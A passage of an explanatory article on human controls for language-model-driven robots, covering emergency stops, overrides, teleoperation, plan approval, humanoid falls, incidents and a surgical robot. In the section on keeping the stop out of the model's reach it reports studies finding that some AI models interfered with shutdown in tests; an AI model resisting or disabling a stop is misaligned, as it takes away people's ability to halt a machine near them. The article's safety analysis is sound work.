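# Human control of robots driven by language models: stopping, overriding, remote operation and plan approval

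## How a language model drives a robot, and the four controls a person can keep

A language-model-driven robot gets its next steps from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, or from a related model that also takes in images. A person makes a request in everyday words, and the model works out a series of steps for the robot to carry out. Research on such robots is new. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in July 2025 for studies of people interacting with a physical or simulated robot that relied on a language model. They found 86 studies that met their criteria, heavily concentrated in 2024 and 2025.

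If the model misjudges a task, the robot acts on that mistake, handling physical objects near people. A person can keep four controls to guard against this: stopping the robot, overriding an action, taking over by remote control (teleoperation), and approving the plan before the robot moves. The robot may be required to wait for approval or allowed to start without it.

### From the request to the motors

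An invented household robot consists of an arm on a wheeled base. Two dirty plates, a crumpled napkin and a small cardboard box full of tablets are on the kitchen table. The owner says "clear the table".

The model needs some description of what is on the table, and Wang and colleagues present several ways to supply one. Developers can write facts about the room into the model's instructions beforehand. Separate vision software can label the objects in the camera picture and send the labels to the model as text. If the model handles images, it can take the picture directly. With labelling, a full box of tablets may reach the language model as only the word "box", with nothing about its contents.

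The model uses the request and the scene to produce a plan, an ordered list of steps: plates to the dishwasher, napkin to the bin, box to the bin. The last step is the mistake, because an unlabelled cardboard box on a messy table is often rubbish and nothing in the model's input shows that this one isn't.

Each step calls one or more skills, which are routines such as "pick" or "go to" that engineers have prepared. Throwing the box away might become `pick(box)`, `go_to(bin)`, `release()`. The skill computes where the gripper should close and what path the arm should follow. The controller, which is conventional software that doesn't process language, turns that path into commands many times a second for the motors that move the arm. Skills and the controller can catch many errors, such as a slipping grasp or a path that runs through the edge of the table. They cannot catch the mistake of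 throwing away the medicine, because every component below the plan has worked correctly if the arm drops it into the bin.

Many systems also return the result of each step to the model, which may then revise the remaining steps. The robot may therefore carry out a different plan from the one someone read at the start.

A vision-language-action model takes the camera images and the request and directly outputs movements, as small displacements of the arm and gripper, updated several times a second or faster. It need not produce a list of steps or use named skills, so the owner has very little to check between making her request and watching the arm move. She may not find out that the medicine is going in the bin until she sees the arm carrying it there. Some designs add a planning model that writes short instructions for the movement model to follow. The owner can read these, but they are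 coarse. For example, "tidy away the box" could mean putting it on the shelf or in the bin.

### Where each control enters

A stop halts the robot's motion, whatever the model's output. It works best when it acts directly on the controller or on the power to the motors, because it then does not depend on the software that has gone wrong. A spoken "stop" that must first pass through speech recognition and the language model lacks that independence. Somebody also has to decide what happens after a stop. If the owner presses the button while the box hangs over the bin, the arm is still holding the box. Cutting the power does not always put the robot in a safe state, the condition in which a halted robot can harm nobody. An arm without power may drop its load, and a walking robot may fall over.

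An override replaces an action the model has chosen and, unlike a stop, lets the robot carry on working by itself. For example, a person might say "Not the box, put that on the shelf", which changes the plan or the skill already running. LILAC, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues review, accepts corrections in ordinary language during a movement and uses them to update the robot's control space in real time. But the correction usually has to go through a language model again, which can get it wrong just as it got the original request wrong.

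In teleoperation, a person moves the robot through a joystick or a headset, from the next room or another country, and the commands go to the controller without passing through the model. When control passes from robot to person, or back, it is called a handover. The owner can start one by taking the controls, and the robot can start one by calling for help, for example after a third failed grasp. Handovers take time because the arm and the operator's controls are in different poses, and the operator has to work out from camera images what the robot was doing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar difficulty in industrial plants under automatic control. She traced part of it to the tasks that automation leaves to people, including taking over when conditions become abnormal.

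Plan approval comes between the plan and the first skill. The robot displays its list, and the arm moves only after a person has read and accepted it. An owner who sees "box to the bin" can delete that line. Two systems in the review by Wang and colleagues work roughly this way. GenComUI draws the model's plan as a visual flow that users can verify before the robot acts, and UJI-Butler has a person check the planned actions.

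The literature does not use these names consistently. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a "Human Override Interface" that is an approval gate, since it holds back risky requests until a person accepts them. In the test scenarios, the software blocked every unapproved high-risk request with the gate in place and none with it removed. That result was almost guaranteed, because nothing else in the system checked for approval. The approvals were drawn at random instead of being made by people, so the test shows that software can make a robot wait, but it does not measure how well a person would judge the requests.

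### Consent and exception

Engineers were arguing about whether a machine should wait for permission long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Their report became famous for a scale of ten levels of automation. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce a later version of it, which runs, in paraphrase:

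1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
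10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Levels 5 and 6 matter most here, and they differ only in what the robot does when nobody responds. At level 5, the table-clearing robot shows its plan and waits. If the owner has gone to answer the door, the medicine is still on the table when she comes back. At level 6, the robot shows the same plan, counts down and starts, so she comes back to find the medicine in the bin. Level 5 is mandatory approval, which means the robot cannot start until a person accepts the plan. Level 6 is one form of optional approval, in which the robot may start without acceptance, although a person can still ask to review the plan, or the robot may ask only in some cases.

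*Plan or not* (2014), a rescue-robot experiment from before language models, compared robots with and without planning software. A person directed a remote robot through a search-and-rescue task and could see only the robot's camera feed. After each completed action, the interface beeped and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one. If the person didn't choose, a robot with planning software carried out the next action in its own plan, while a robot without it kept waiting.

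Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale for putting human control and machine autonomy at opposite ends of a single line, which makes every gain in one look like a loss in the other. It proposes two separate dimensions, so that a system can score high on both. Plan approval fits these two dimensions better than it fits the scale. A robot that plans a whole job, waits for a person's approval and then does the job is highly automated and firmly under human control, but the scale puts it in the middle. Coarser categories do not help either. Wang and colleagues coded the robots in their 86 studies as fully autonomous, semi-autonomous or teleoperated, and these categories are too broad to distinguish a robot that waits for approval from one that acts when a countdown ends.

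Aviation calls these two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) defines management by consent as automation that works towards its goals by itself but needs its manager's consent before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation performs everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to factory management, and quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant has already marked the exceptions.

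Billings found consent attractive because it keeps pilots aware of what the system is about to do and gives them a chance to step in. But he said the consent has to be informed, and he thought nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. He also warned that pilots resent tasks that exist only to prove they are still in the cockpit, and find ways around them. A robot that asked for approval before every wipe of a cloth would invite much the same response.

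In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots expressed a strong preference for consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not very critical. This shift is an argument against fixing one rule for a whole machine. Substantial numbers of the pilots also reported that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both.

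Designers of software agents, which are language models that act on files and online services and have no body, have developed similar controls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists approval before each consequential action, review after the action, and escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, makes it stop and ask. Review after the action works poorly for robots because it works only while someone can still undo the result, and a robot's results are often harder to undo than an edit to a file. According to Billings, Douglas had earlier set a similar limit on its MD-11 airliner by not fully automating any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. By that standard, the robot could throw away the napkin without asking but would have to ask about the box.

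### How much time a control needs

Stop, override and teleoperation, when a person uses them on a moving robot, all have to win a race. The person has to notice the error and decide to act, the command has to reach the robot, and the robot has to come to a halt (or, for an override or a takeover, change course), all before the harm is done:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

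Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the moment the error first becomes visible to the moment the damage happens. In an invented example, the gripper opens three seconds after the arm turns towards the bin. An owner who is watching needs 1 second to notice and 0.7 to decide, pressing the button takes 0.3, and the arm takes 0.4 to brake. The total is 2.4 seconds, so she saves the medicine. If she is looking at her phone and needs 2 seconds to notice, the total is 3.4 and the stop comes too late. A remote operator as alert as the watching owner also needs 3.4 seconds if the picture and the command are each delayed by half a second. Real values depend a good deal on how the person stops the robot. A spoken command, for instance, takes effect only after someone has said it and software has recognised it.

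The deadline also depends on what counts as harm. If the box lands in a dry bin, the owner can still take it out, so the deadline is the next time someone empties the bin. If the arm tips the tablets into a sink full of water, the deadline is the moment they leave the gripper.

Noticing a problem and deciding to intervene are harder to speed up than a brake, because waiting for more evidence leaves less time to act. An arm that reaches for the medicine box might be about to set it safely aside. The person can't tell that it will throw the box away until it turns towards the bin, and by then there is less time to stop it. Dekker and Woods studied this trade-off with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, who had to resolve simulated incidents under proposed rules that let aircraft choose their own routes and left controllers to handle the exceptions. Controllers found it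 hard to justify intervening early, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse. Computer alerts did not remove the dilemma, because designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults grow because they could not tell whether stepping in would interfere with the automatic correction.

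Plan approval does not require a quick reaction. The robot has not started moving, so the owner can take a minute to read the list, or walk over to the table and open the box. But she can judge only what the plan shows, and she cannot tell from "Box to the bin" that the box is full. If the vision software had already labelled the medicine as just a "box", the error happened before the plan was made and is not visible in it. A photograph next to each step would help with that, but not if the gripper later closed on the wrong object or the model revised the remaining steps after she had accepted them. If a vision-language-action model moves the arm directly, she may have no plan to approve beyond her own request.

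## Stopping a robot arm by voice and by button

The Danish company Universal Robots makes the UR3e, a small industrial arm with six joints that lifts up to 3 kg and reaches half a metre from its base. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting a UR3e to a language model at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and adding a spoken stop command. A person can also stop the arm by pressing the red emergency stop button on its handheld control panel.

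### How the arm takes commands

The system records sound continuously and sends it to AssemblyAI, an outside company that converts speech to text. The text reaches the planner only if the sentence ends with the word "execute".

Sangchai and colleagues built the planner in two versions. In one, the language model writes the list of steps itself. In the other, it translates the request into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional solver plans the steps. In both versions, the steps become calls to a fixed set of skills, and the model never writes code that the arm runs. In 65 trials on 13 tasks, the first version succeeded every time and the second 91% of the time. The second was less reliable because the solver requires error-free PDDL, and the model sometimes got the syntax wrong.

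Both versions show a human-readable plan before the arm moves. In one demonstration, the user responds to a plan with "Swap the action order", and the system works out a new sequence before executing anything. The solver also provides a check, because it finds no plan for a goal the arm cannot achieve. That check wouldn't prevent the medicine in the table-clearing example from being thrown away, since the arm can throw a box away. Sangchai and colleagues write that review by a person "effectively mitigates action hallucinations", but they only demonstrate it and do not count how many wrong plans people caught or missed. They also don't say what the arm does if nobody answers, so it is unclear whether approval is required.

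When the word "stop" appears in the transcript, the speech software halts the arm through a high-priority channel that bypasses the planner. The arm then stays still until someone says "okay".

### How far the arm travels before it halts

Sangchai and colleagues measured how long the system took to process a spoken emergency stop while the arm was moving. The average was 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds. They do not report the number of trials, the speed of the arm, whether timing began at the start or the end of the spoken word, or whether it continued until the arm stopped moving.

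If the arm keeps its speed for the whole 1.41 seconds, the distance it covers is speed multiplied by time:

$$0.25\ \text{m/s} \times 1.41\ \text{s} \approx 0.35\ \text{m} \qquad\qquad 1\ \text{m/s} \times 1.41\ \text{s} = 1.41\ \text{m}$$

These distances are slightly too long if the measured time includes braking. The lower speed, 0.25 m/s, is the UR3e's initial speed limit in manual mode, which is used for programming, when a person may be standing within reach. According to Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026), the tool at the end of the arm can move at up to about 3 m/s. At 0.25 m/s, the arm covers more than two thirds of its reach before the spoken stop takes effect. At 1 m/s, a straight movement would normally be over by then, because the arm would need 1.41 m to keep moving that long, and no straight line inside its working area is that long.

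The watchful owner in the earlier example had three seconds to keep the medicine out of the bin. She managed it in 2.4 seconds with a button, but with this spoken stop she would need 3.11 seconds, which would be too late.

The average also does not show the slow cases, which matter most for safety. If the 0.14 is a standard deviation, a stop that takes 1.7 seconds would not be unusual. The delay could also be much longer, because the sound has to reach AssemblyAI's service and the text has to come back. If the connection fails, saying "stop" does nothing. Sangchai and colleagues do not report a test with a slow or broken connection.

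The evidence that the system recognises "stop" is also thin. Three participants read out about 30 commands each, and the software transcribed 97.9% of the words correctly on average. "Stop" was on the list once, so the test included only three utterances of it, all recognised correctly. A recogniser that missed one "stop" in five would still get three out of three about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The latency trials must have added some successful stops, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts succeeded or failed. It also doesn't describe a test with background noise or with people shouting, as someone probably would in an emergency.

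Sangchai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human intervention "remains preemptive regardless of the complexity of the current AI task". This is plausible, since the planner is not involved in the stop, but showing it would require timing the stop with the planner idle and again with it busy, and they report only one average. They also take a latency below 1.5 seconds as proof that a robot can run on such a system without compromising its hardware safety. But the UR3e's built-in protections, such as its speed and force limits, work no matter how long the spoken stop takes. The experiment shows that a voice command can halt this arm in under two seconds when the service responds, which is useful for pausing the arm but not reliable enough for an emergency stop.

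### What happens when someone presses the button

Universal Robots publishes the UR3e's stopping times as graphs, so the single figures here are for the closest arm, the older UR3, which has the same reach and payload. Universal Robots' *UR3 Manual De Usuario* gives about 300 milliseconds as a realistic maximum for its emergency stop. In that time the arm would travel at most 7.5 cm at 0.25 m/s, or 30 cm at 1 m/s. The manual also calculates a worst case, in which all the joint monitoring fails at once while the arm is moving at full speed, of 1.25 seconds, which is still shorter than the average spoken stop.

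The comparison slightly favors the button, because the 300 milliseconds do not include the time it takes to reach it. The two stops differ by about 1.1 seconds, so someone who needs longer than that to get to the control panel would stop the arm sooner by speaking. Someone whose hands are full or trapped may have no other way to stop it. These are good reasons to have a spoken stop as well as a button.

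Stops can also leave the motors in different states. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table describes how they work on Universal Robots' arms, according to the company's *Safety FAQ* and *Glossary*.

| Category | How the arm stops | Power to the motors | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | Off immediately | A fault, or a broken safety limit |
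| 1 | The arm slows down under control, along its programmed path | Off once the arm is still | The emergency stop button |
| 2 | The arm slows down under control and holds its position | Stays on | A protective stop, for example when someone crosses a light curtain |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. The red button on the UR3e triggers a category 1 stop, which also cuts power to the tool at the end of the arm. If the arm is holding the medicine box over the bin, the gripper may drop it, depending on how the gripper behaves without power. Sangchai and colleagues do not give a category for their spoken stop, but the motors presumably keep their power, as in category 2, because one word is enough to resume the movement.

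### Why "okay" is a bad way to restart

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the international rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must always be available and override every other function. The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it by hand, and until then no start command may work on whatever it has stopped. The reset must not start the machine; a person has to give a separate command to do that.

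On the UR3e, the button locks when pressed. A person has to twist it clockwise to release it and then restore power before work can resume. The switch maker IDEC quotes a clause of the standard that requires a machine's instructions to tell users to inspect the machine and find the reason for the stop before they release the button. The separate steps give people time to notice if somebody's hand is still in the gripper.

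On the Chulalongkorn arm, saying "okay" restarts a stopped task. It is one of the most common words in conversation, and people are especially likely to say it after a fright. A colleague who asks "Are you okay?" could set the arm moving again. The software might respond only when the word stands alone, or only to the person who gave the command, but Sangchai and colleagues describe no such check. A command for a new task has to end with "execute", so it is harder to start a task by accident than to restart one that somebody has just stopped in alarm.

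Replacing "okay" with a rarer phrase would reduce accidental restarts, but it would still combine the reset and the restart in one command. A safer version would keep the arm still until someone had looked at it and pressed a physical button, then wait for a new command.

### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

The stop must not depend on the language model, or on any software that the model can change. The Chulalongkorn arm meets the first condition for its planning model, because "stop" bypasses it. But the spoken stop still depends on speech recognition, which is also a trained model, and on a network connection and a company outside the laboratory.

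The red button also depends on some software, because its signal travels from the control panel to the arm's safety controller as data. That software has one narrow job, and an outside testing body has certified it. Universal Robots describes two independent safety channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable a safety function. None of this involves the language model or the internet. An engineer can test any robot for the same independence by unplugging the network, crashing the planning software and then pressing stop while the arm is moving.

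The second condition matters more as models get more freedom. On the Chulalongkorn arm, the fixed set of skills gives the model no obvious way to alter the speech software. A model that can write and run its own code on the robot's computer might shut down the program that listens for "stop", or slow it down by overloading the processor, as a side effect of trying to finish its task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a team at Google DeepMind, attributed this to ambiguous instructions. If that explanation is right, clearer instructions would help, but nobody can write instructions for every situation a robot will meet, and a stop on separate hardware works regardless of the instructions.

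The newest edition of the safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025, allows only one source at a time to command the robot. Outside software, which would include a language-model planner, needs explicit permission to do so, and the person holding the control panel can always take control back. Universal Robots plans to have its arms certified to this edition by January 2027.

New arms certified to that edition will also need an enabling switch on the control panel. In manual mode, the arm moves only while a person holds this switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. A spoken stop is harder to give in a panic, because the person has to say a particular word clearly enough for software to recognise it. But the switch has no effect in automatic mode, when the arm runs its tasks without anyone holding a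 control, so it is little help if the arm is carrying out a bad plan in that mode.

### Letting any voice halt the robot

Sangchai and colleagues describe no check on who is speaking, so presumably anyone within range of the microphone can halt the arm. If the software reacts to the word "stop" wherever it appears, a television can also halt the arm, as can a person on the phone who says "I'll stop by later".

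The harm from these false alarms depends mainly on the kind of stop they trigger. Suppose stray speech halts a household robot ten times a day. If the robot only pauses and someone needs ten seconds to restart it, the household loses less than two minutes a day. If each halt cuts the power and restarting takes two minutes, the household loses twenty, and the owner may well switch the feature off. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, a guide from another maker of robot arms, adds that a category 0 stop can wear the joint brakes and shorten the robot's life. So a spoken stop should normally hold the arm still with the power on, and only the button should cut the power.

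It makes sense to let anyone stop the robot by voice but to be strict about who can restart it, because a missed stop can do far more harm than a few unnecessary pauses. Accepting stop commands only from recognized voices would prevent many false alarms and pranks, but a visitor who was the first to see a child's fingers near the gripper could not stop the robot. Checking the voice would also take time, and the check might reject the owner's own voice when she screams.

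ISO likewise requires stop buttons to be designed so that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing them. This works only if the robot can halt safely at any moment. An arm bolted to a table usually can, as long as its gripper doesn't let go, but a robot that falls over when its power is cut can't.

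## Stopping a humanoid that falls when its power is cut

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, so it falls when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Fixed arms and warehouse vehicles reach a safe state by losing power, and testing bodies can certify that reaction to the strictest levels in the usual standards. A walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill that it has to maintain actively, and there is no certified way yet to bring it to that state.

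Humanoids are also getting heavier. Some weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you".

A rough calculation shows how little time a bystander would have. Suppose the robot is a stiff, uniform stick of height $h$ that tips over about its feet. If $\theta$ is its tilt from the vertical and $g$ is gravity, then

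$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{3g}{2h}\sin\theta$$

A 1.7 m stick that starts tilted 5 degrees from vertical hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 m/s. If a humanoid's knees give way instead, its body can drop in about half a second. The watchful owner in the table-clearing example needed 1.7 seconds just to notice a problem and decide what to do.

Leaving the power on does not mean the robot can freeze, either. In the simplest model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is at height $z$ and moves forward at speed $v$ can come to rest only if it puts a foot down at a distance

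$$x = v\sqrt{z/g}$$

ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.9 m up, that is about 30 cm. A robot that locks its joints in mid-stride topples forwards, so it may need another step after someone has pressed stop, and the floor has to be clear where the foot lands.

### Four ways to halt

Cutting the power is the simplest response because it works even if everything else on the robot has failed. A gentler version makes the joints resist movement, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual of a four-legged robot, describes a button on the robot's rear that does this to every joint, after which the robot "may settle to the floor". The manual warns against using the button for everyday stops because repeated use can add risk. On a two-legged robot, this resistance slows a fall but doesn't prevent it.

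Falls can also damage the robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid called the PM01 had cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and broken actuators after one or two falls without protection. With soft protectors, it fell more than thirty times without visible damage. These tests measured damage to the robot, which may differ from injury to a person underneath it.

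A robot that holds a balanced stance avoids falling, but its battery, motors, balance sensors and control software must keep working for as long as it stands there. A robot that sits or folds down needs them for only a few seconds, and then someone can safely cut the power. A robot that first steps away from people must also detect reliably where they are. It keeps walking after someone has told it to stop, and they may have given that command because it had failed to detect a person.

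The times below are rough estimates for a robot about 1.7 m tall.

| Response | What must keep working | Time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | 0.5 to 1.2 seconds to reach the floor | The robot lands on someone |
| Hold a balanced stance | Battery, motors, balance sensors, control software | About a second, longer if it needs several steps | It falls later if one of these fails |
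| Sit or fold down | The same, until it is down | 2 to 3 seconds | It traps someone who is very close |
| Step away, then stop | The same, plus detection of people | Several seconds | It walks into someone it has not detected |

Folding down looks like the best default for a robot that still works, because the robot ends up with its power off in a position it can't fall from. It is too slow if an arm is already pressing someone against a wall. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person are the most common type, with 18 events, but blows from an arm, the torso or a swinging leg add up to 25. A good stop would therefore halt the arms at once and let the legs keep balancing, although a robot in the middle of a fast movement may need its arms to balance.

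### Predicting whether a stop will work

Whether a humanoid can stop without falling depends on what it is doing when the command arrives. Stopping is easy with both feet on the ground but may be impossible halfway through a kick. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a state as safely stoppable if a fixed fallback controller can bring the robot from that state to a stable posture without a dangerous event. The paper describes a neural network trained to recognise such states while the robot works.

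*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between standing and a softened fall when the robot is told to stop. One network is trained to bring the robot to a stable stand. Two estimators predict whether it will succeed, one learning from the results of earlier attempts and the other from physical measurements of the robot's state. If they predict failure, the robot stops trying to stand and damps its joints, since a softened fall is better than a failed attempt to stay up.

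In simulation, a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses taken from recordings of human movement, and failed from the other 6,500 or so. When the estimators predicted success, they were right 99.78% of the time, but they also predicted success in 3.89% of the cases in which the robot could not stop. A simulator also does not reproduce every real-world condition, such as worn joints or wet floors.

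These methods also make it harder to follow the rule that a stop should not depend on a trained model. The stop can work without the language model, but the software that keeps the robot balanced is now often a neural network too, and certifying it is much harder than certifying a switch that cuts the power.

### What the makers do

The German company Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid called the 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if the robot detects a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, it first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep the fall within a small area, but Reger gave no test results and did not say how the robot would collapse this way if it lost all power.

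According to the same report, Agility Robotics, an American company, keeps its humanoid Digit inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an emergency stop switch that triggers a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. The cage protects people if this stop fails.

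Agility wants Digit to work beside people, which requires the robot to detect them reliably. The company is building the detection system partly on technology from the chip maker NVIDIA. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware, software and inspection services, and named Agility as its first user. The announcement gives no date for Digit to leave its cage, and the robot still needs outside certification.

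NVIDIA's Halos puts the decision to halt a robot on a separate system. NVIDIA describes this "Functional Safety Island" as a part of the computer with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. In one design for factories and warehouses, a program with fixed rules runs on the island and uses cameras around the site to detect people. The program can send the robot a stop signal or change its speed, and it can switch off some of the robot's own safety functions when the cameras show that the area is clear.

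NVIDIA's worked example is a forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors detect the trailer walls as obstacles, so the system mutes the sensors while nobody is nearby. It restores them when a worker steps into the loading area, a camera is blocked or the light fails. This should reduce needless stops, but if the cameras' AI software misses a worker in good light, the forklift's sensors stay muted.

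A forklift stays upright when it stops, but NVIDIA's account does not explain how a humanoid would do so after the signal arrives. The robot's balance software, which is outside the island, would still have to carry out the stop. Amit Goel, who leads NVIDIA's robotics ecosystem work, told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Frequent communication may allow gentler responses than a full stop, but every extra connection makes it harder to prove that a fault on one side cannot reach the other.

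Some companies avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts its robots' batteries and electronics low in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall."

### Accidents with performing humanoids

In March 2026 a video spread of a humanoid dancing against a table at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, and knocking things off it. Employees blamed human error, and ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that one of them had apparently started the high-energy routine by accident. Haidilao denied that the robot was malfunctioning or out of control. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, the company said that staff had brought the robot closer to the table at a guest's request and that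 its movements were preprogrammed, which would mean that no language model chose them.

Three employees dragged the robot away by a strap at its neck while its arms and legs kept moving, according to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*. The article cites Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, who said that the robot should have an emergency stop but that the staff did not seem to know how to use it. It is unclear what ended the dance. An emergency stop that cut the power while the employees were dragging the robot could have dropped it onto them.

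On 1 June 2026 a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that the robot was probably a Unitree G1, that there were no clear barriers, and that, according to his mother, the boy was not seriously harmed. Nobody has established why the kick hit him, and the entry gives no evidence that a language model was involved. Reports conflict on what happened next. *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι*, on the Greek site Newsbeast, says the robot regained its balance and carried on, while the Albanian-language *Roboti godet femijen gjate nje performance ne Kine* says the performance stopped.

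City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a robot kicked a girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025. The case became widely known in August 2026, and it makes it hard to accept humanoid makers' statement to the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody seriously hurt by one of the robots. A staff member was controlling the robot with a remote, and a museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. Because the person directly controlling the robot caused the injury, a stop button in the same person's hand would have helped only if that person had seen the danger in time.

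A robot may keep moving after it falls. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child in China* describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in May 2026 and then began throwing kung-fu kicks. A humanoid needs to detect that it has fallen and stop its routine, or it may hurt bystanders who come to help.

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that barriers, viewing distances and the operator's ability to trigger an emergency stop quickly often depend on the judgement of whoever is working that day. Of these, a barrier is the most useful against a kick, because the kick is over before most people could reach the stop button.

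### The standard still in preparation

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill this gap, covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

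Work on the ISO standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. That timetable fits the mid-2028 publication date in the Wall Street Journal report. In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, with a wider vote and final approval still to come. Novanta says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, which could let each company decide whether its robot stays standing or folds down.

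The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It would not cover restaurants, amusement parks or museums, nor would it cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. For mobile robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

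## Correcting a surgical robot in words while it works

A person can override a robot's action by speaking to it. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) allows this kind of control in surgery. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that it carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body, succeeding every time without human intervention. The team, mostly from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, ran it on a da Vinci, a surgical robot that surgeons normally operate by hand.

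### Two models with a sentence between them

SRT-H uses two neural networks. The upper one generates short English instructions from the surgical camera's images. The lower one uses each instruction and the camera images to control the robot's arms.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper model produces an output every three seconds. It contains the next step ("place second clip on left tube"), a correction ("move right arm to the right"), and a yes-or-no flag indicating whether the robot needs correcting. The flag determines which of the two instructions the lower model receives. The lower model then generates about two seconds of movement.

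This arrangement lets the robot recover from its own mistakes. In one video on the *SRT-H* web page, the clipping tool moves toward two tubes at once, and the upper model redirects it to one.

The upper model's instructions are ordinary sentences, so a person can give one instead. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken correction. The surgeon doesn't touch the controls, and the robot keeps working. The surgeon can also monitor the upper model's instructions. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins team, told Courthouse News that the surgeon "can read or listen to what the robot wants to perform". But an instruction such as "place second clip on left tube" doesn't specify exactly where the clip will go, so the surgeon still has to watch the instruments.

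### What the eight operations tested

The robot performed the clipping and cutting phase, which *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. Then it puts three clips on one tube, usually the bile duct leading from the gallbladder, and cuts the tube, returning to a home position after each action. It repeats this on the second tube, usually an artery.

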